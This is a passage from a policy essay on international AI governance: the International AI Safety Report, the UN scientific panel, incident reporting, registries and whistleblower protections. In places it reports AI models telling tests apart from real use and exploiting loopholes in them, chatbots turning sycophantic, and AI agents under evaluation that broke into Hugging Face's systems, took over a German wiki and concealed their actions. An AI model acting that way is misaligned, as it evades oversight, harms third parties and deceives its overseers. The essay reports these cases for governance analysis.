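As chair, Bengio has final responsibility for the report. Under him, lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl and the chapter leads direct a team of more than 30. Including advisers and reviewers, over 100 experts take part. The writers review existing research. They do no monitoring of their own and make no specific policy recommendations.

Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to an Expert Advisory Panel, senior academic advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 18 companies that sent reviewers in 2026. The companies could correct mistakes about their own systems, but the procedure did not require them to provide unpublished data.

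*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists an advisory panel with one member nominated by each of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The countries include China, India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The nominees advise on the content, but the writers decide which of their comments to accept. The report therefore avoids the IPCC's line-by-line approval, and no single country can block it. For the same reason, the text binds no one, and a disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

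The secretariat organizes the work. In 2026, nine of its 14 members worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the other five at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio advises. Britain has given the report the steady administrative support that GPAI lacked. But Pouget and colleagues had wanted an international organization to host it permanently, and the report still depends heavily on one government's willingness to keep supporting it.

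### What the 2026 report found

Bengio and colleagues reported that reliable safety testing before release had become harder. Models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities. This weakens any assessment that relies on published test results, including their own report.

They also found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. At that pace, a figure in one annual edition could be too low by a factor of three by the time the next appeared. The key updates help reduce this problem, but the writers still have to wait for others to take the measurements.

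The report centers on what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Evidence is also lacking on some harms that are already happening. Researchers have documented many cases of people using AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

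GAIO's incident database would have addressed part of this gap, but a count of incidents does not give a rate. Two hundred reported frauds would be alarming for a system with 10,000 users and much less so for one with 500 million. The registry would have supplied the number of people each system affects. The Safety Report can describe the gap, but its writers have no mandate to collect either kind of data.

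### American withdrawal and later use

Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final version. The first edition had listed the US Department of Commerce, which did not answer a reporter's questions about the change. Nobody has established whether the officials objected to the content. The decision may have been part of a wider retreat from international bodies, since the United States had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January.

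In practice, the report did not need the American government's support. The writers published on schedule, and the big American developers reviewed the draft. The loss is political, because the government with the most influence over the leading AI companies has no stake in the findings. Bengio's view was that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

In August 2026, researchers from universities, AI companies and governments issued *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a list of problems that they think safety researchers should work on. They drew their proposals from the Safety Report and other recent research agendas, and Bengio sat on the steering committee. The Safety Report's writers had published two updates in the last three months of 2025 because AI was developing so quickly, but no further edition or key update appears to have come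 out between February and early December 2026.

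## The UN scientific panel and the monitoring left to others, 2024 to 2026

Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to assess AI broadly over several years, with governments closely involved. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does cover AI broadly, but it reports every year and governments have no say over its findings. Like the International AI Safety Report, it reviews existing research and does no monitoring.

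The panel began as a recommendation from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which the UN formed in October 2023. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. It recommended a scientific panel that would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on how AI could help development, and extra reports when new risks appeared. It named the IPCC and the UN's committee on atomic radiation among the precedents, but thought that none suited AI well enough to copy.

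The advisory body also recommended a regular policy dialogue, where governments could voluntarily report AI incidents that had stretched or overwhelmed their own agencies. In September 2024 governments agreed to create the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. The UN General Assembly set the terms for both in August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution lists seven groups of topics for the dialogue, from safe systems to open-source software, but does not include AI incidents.

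Neither the resolution nor the passages on the panel in the Compact and the advisory body's report mention GAIO. In 2023 the Carnegie Council sent its submission to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy, who now coordinates the panel's secretariat. He may well have known of the proposal, but no document shows that he or anyone else used it in designing the panel.

### Forty experts and no council of governments

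Under the resolution, the panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. Each year the members must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and may add thematic briefs. They can draw only on existing research. Military AI is outside their mandate, so they can do little about the arms race that GAIO was meant to help calm by providing shared facts.

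Unlike the IPCC, the UN panel has no plenary of governments to set its rules and approve its summaries. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The General Assembly appoints the members from a list recommended by the Secretary-General, and can then question the co-chairs up to twice a year. Governments do keep one source of leverage, because the Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during a review of the Compact due in 2027, before the first members finish their three years.

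Developing countries wanted to give governments a light role in guiding the panel's administration, but rich countries strongly opposed it. Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the two sides settled on a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed rules. The panel's leaders therefore have to decide for themselves how members choose evidence, review drafts and settle disagreements. The panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual report.

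An earlier plan would have given governments more power. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to combine scientific rigor with political legitimacy. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the annual report, and a council of 40 elected member states would approve it by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. A government that disliked a passage could add a dissenting footnote. The three argued that governments would use and publicize the report more if they had some influence over it, and that majority voting would prevent one or two governments from delaying it.

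With 40 states on the council, 27 votes would carry the report and 14 opponents could block it. Blocking would be much harder than in the IPCC, where a single country can hold up a summary. But Morse and colleagues would also have let 27 governments change the text over the experts' objections, which IPCC delegates normally cannot do. It is easy to imagine a majority that large on a question such as whether AI is widening the gap between rich and poor countries.

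Morse and colleagues proposed stricter limits on industry ties than the resolution sets. They would have barred anyone with current ties to industry or government from the expert committee, and allowed at most three experts with industry ties in each of four working groups. The resolution requires candidates to disclose their interests but does not disqualify them for having any.

### The vote and the first report

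In February 2026, Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, submitted 40 names for the panel, chosen from more than 2,600 applicants. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. Ukraine objected to a Russian member. Russia, China and US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor.

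Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Lovelace said Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent. Guterres argued that the panel would let all countries, whatever their technical capacity, take part in debates about AI "on an equal footing".

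The American objection fits the panel poorly because the panel has no authority to make rules or even recommend them. The United States also had not called for a vote when the Assembly created the panel six months earlier. The objection has more force against the annual dialogue where the panel presents its report, because in 2027 the dialogue's co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for governing AI. Guterres's case is strongest for countries without their own AI institute. A report could inform them, but they would still lack the staff and computing power to test a model.

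The members first met on March 3, 2026, and elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. They had only about three months to prepare a report for the first dialogue, in Geneva in July. They held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, and published a preliminary report on July 1. The next annual report is due for the second dialogue, in May 2027, according to the page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

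The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covered far more than the Safety Report. Its seven areas include health, agriculture, jobs, human rights and child safety, and it gave examples of benefits as well as harms, such as the more than three million researchers who now use protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. The panel's main warning was that safeguards are not keeping up with AI's capabilities. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and that institutions able to do so independently are still "embryonic". The panel wrote that governments face an "evidence dilemma", a term the Safety Report had used five months earlier.

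Some overlap was likely, since Bengio leads both efforts and both draw on the same research. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be. Bengio's dual role also gives the two bodies the kind of personal link that Pouget and colleagues recommended.

### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The panel devoted its first thematic brief to assessing the break-in, and published it on September 21, as heads of government gathered in New York.

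Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let it do so. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that all three conditions were present in this case. The panel drew an immediate lesson about neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that the next one would be stopped.

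OpenAI had confirmed its role on July 21, so the panel took two months to produce the brief. The GAIO proposal called for this kind of quick assessment of new developments. However, the panel released the text as an "advance unedited version", and the resolution gives the panel no right to demand a company's records. Those records are likely to contain much of the relevant evidence about an incident inside a company's own testing program.

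### Doubts about independence and responsibility

Governments from both rich and poor countries wanted to keep the panel independent of large technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. These members know things about advanced AI that few academics do, and the other 36 can outvote them. They may still have an interest in how the panel describes their employers' products, and there is no published record of who worked on which passage.

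Funding raises a similar problem. The resolution directs the UN to support the panel within existing resources and invites voluntary contributions. The preliminary report lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the private Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, pointed out that the report gave no amounts or conditions for the donations and that the panel had published no declarations of its members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. Dignum had sat on the advisory body that recommended the panel, so the criticism came from a supporter of the idea.

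A more serious allegation followed in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. No stronger source has confirmed the story as a whole. One possible conflict is easier to document. The *Guardian* disclosed that Omidyar Network had announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic. That disclosure appears in *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026), an article on the partisan American website BizPac Review.

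None of this shows that a donor changed a finding. The panel's September brief criticized OpenAI, but OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so that criticism is not evidence either way on whether a stake in Anthropic affects the panel's findings. Publishing the amounts, the conditions and each member's interests would do more to answer that question. The resolution already calls for voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names only weakly meets that standard.

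Tucker and colleagues also criticized the panel's use of evidence. The preliminary report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them. The members also played down their disagreements, although their mandate is to document them. The report presents a "broad consensus" and notes that no member need endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which findings members disputed. Using the IPCC's standard phrases for confidence would help with this and would not require government approval.

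Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, raised a different objection, that the panel's members wrote about AI systems as if nobody had made them. The OECD's 2019 definition of AI referred to "human-defined objectives", while the panel describes machines that "perceive, learn and act" and leaves out where their objectives come from. According to the preliminary report, chatbots "developed sycophancy", a tendency to flatter and agree with users. Salvaggio replied that companies trained models in ways that strengthened this tendency and then released them. He wanted the panel to follow the IPCC, which says plainly that human activity causes global warming.

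This criticism of the wording is fair, and it matters in practice because describing chatbots as flattering, without mentioning training methods and business models, leaves a government with nobody to regulate. The September press release has the same fault, reporting that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" without saying who overlooked them. But Salvaggio goes too far in treating descriptions of deceptive behavior as a distraction from the companies. A developer can be fully responsible for a system and still fail to foresee what it will do, so a regulator needs to know both who is responsible and how the system behaves.

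### Incident reporting

Various organizations have taken on the monitoring functions proposed for GAIO. The OECD runs the closest equivalent to the proposed incident database. Its AI incidents monitor, online since late 2023, uses software to find news reports of harm or potential harm from AI around the world and sort them into entries, but no one is required to report incidents to it.

The OECD's monitor, for example, classified the Hugging Face breach from a press article and summarized it with AI in *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026). A second OECD entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), covers the same breach along with the agents' takeover of a German programming site, so anyone counting entries could count the attack twice. Both entries carry a notice that they do not represent the OECD's official views.

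A monitor that depends on the press also misses whatever companies keep quiet. Five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Two other AI labs then made their own disclosures. If the agents had broken out without reaching another company's systems, outsiders might have learned of it much later or not at all. The airlines' practice that Mulgan admired covers such near misses.

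In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, which is close to the standard format proposed for GAIO. It has 29 criteria, such as what happened, how severe the harm was and who suffered it. A complete report must cover seven of them, but using the framework is voluntary. The AI Incident Database, a separate nonprofit project, relies on submissions from the public, which editors check.

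The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must report them to national authorities, normally within 15 days and within 10 if someone has died. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the core rules for systems like hiring tools to as late as December 2027. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, also within 15 days.

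These laws fill only part of the gap. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, such as a death, damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so it leaves out most near misses. The Act also exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were under evaluation, so the duty to report may not have covered them. Companies report to the authorities, not the public. The Commission has said it wants its reporting to align with the OECD's framework, but no rule requires European or Californian reports to go to a shared international database.

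### Registries of AI systems

GAIO's registry would have covered the most important AI systems anywhere in the world, whereas existing registries cover particular places and uses. The AI Act provides for an EU database in which providers must register most kinds of high-risk system before putting them on the market, and public authorities must register their use of them. The public can read most entries, but those on policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section.

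A system that scores welfare recipients for fraud would probably belong in the EU database, because the Act treats decisions about public benefits as high-risk. A general chatbot with 500 million users would not belong there unless somebody sold it for a high-risk purpose. China takes nearly the reverse approach, with its Cyberspace Administration requiring companies to file details of algorithms that can shape public opinion and of generative AI services open to the public. It publishes lists of them.

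Other governments mostly list their own systems. The Netherlands has a public register of algorithms used by government bodies, Britain requires central departments to publish records of the algorithms they use, and American federal agencies publish inventories of how they use AI. A private insurer's claims system could be missing from all three, however many people it affects. The lists also use different formats, so a researcher cannot easily tell whether two countries have bought the same product.

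None of them supplies the figures that GAIO needed to judge importance. The EU database records a system's purpose, its provider and the countries where it is available, but not how many people it affects or how long they use it. The nearest compulsory figure comes from another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms and search engines to publish their number of European users every six months. OpenAI publishes this figure for ChatGPT's search feature, but it leaves out users outside Europe and use of the rest of ChatGPT.

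### Industry data

Combining data on the AI industry is the GAIO function that other organizations now perform best. Stanford's yearly AI Index covers investment, research, jobs and public opinion. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps free databases of AI models, chips and data centers and updates them throughout the year. The UN panel's preliminary report cites Epoch's data on models.

Both projects depend on what companies publish and on estimates for the rest. The UN panel reported that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The same shares appear in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, who compiled data on 500 machines from public sources. They estimated that their data covered 10% to 20% of the world's capacity in such machines. If Chinese companies are more secretive than American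 ones, China's true share could be higher.

Companies have to disclose very little of this. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks when a model's training passes 10²⁵ computing operations, and listed companies publish their total capital spending. No international rule requires a private AI company to report its spending, its computing power or how people use its products. Stanford and Epoch choose their own subjects and raise their own money, so governments cannot count on either to keep a particular data series going.

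### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees might disclose information that their companies withhold. The AI Office opened a confidential channel in November 2025 for people to report breaches of the AI Act, and the EU's general whistleblower rules have protected those people since August 2026. The rules protect reports of lawbreaking, so an engineer who reveals a danger that no law forbids has a weaker claim to protection. Many of the people with the most to reveal also work outside the EU, in the United States.

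California's law forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law itself. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learned that a client was misusing a model, or an engineer on another team, would have to rely on more general employment law.

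Neither the EU nor California pays AI whistleblowers a reward, the incentive the GAIO proposal envisaged. A researcher at a leading lab may hold company shares worth far more than their salary, and protection from dismissal does little for someone who fears losing those shares. An employee in a country without such laws can still write to the UN panel, but the panel has no mandate to investigate the report and no power to protect the sender.
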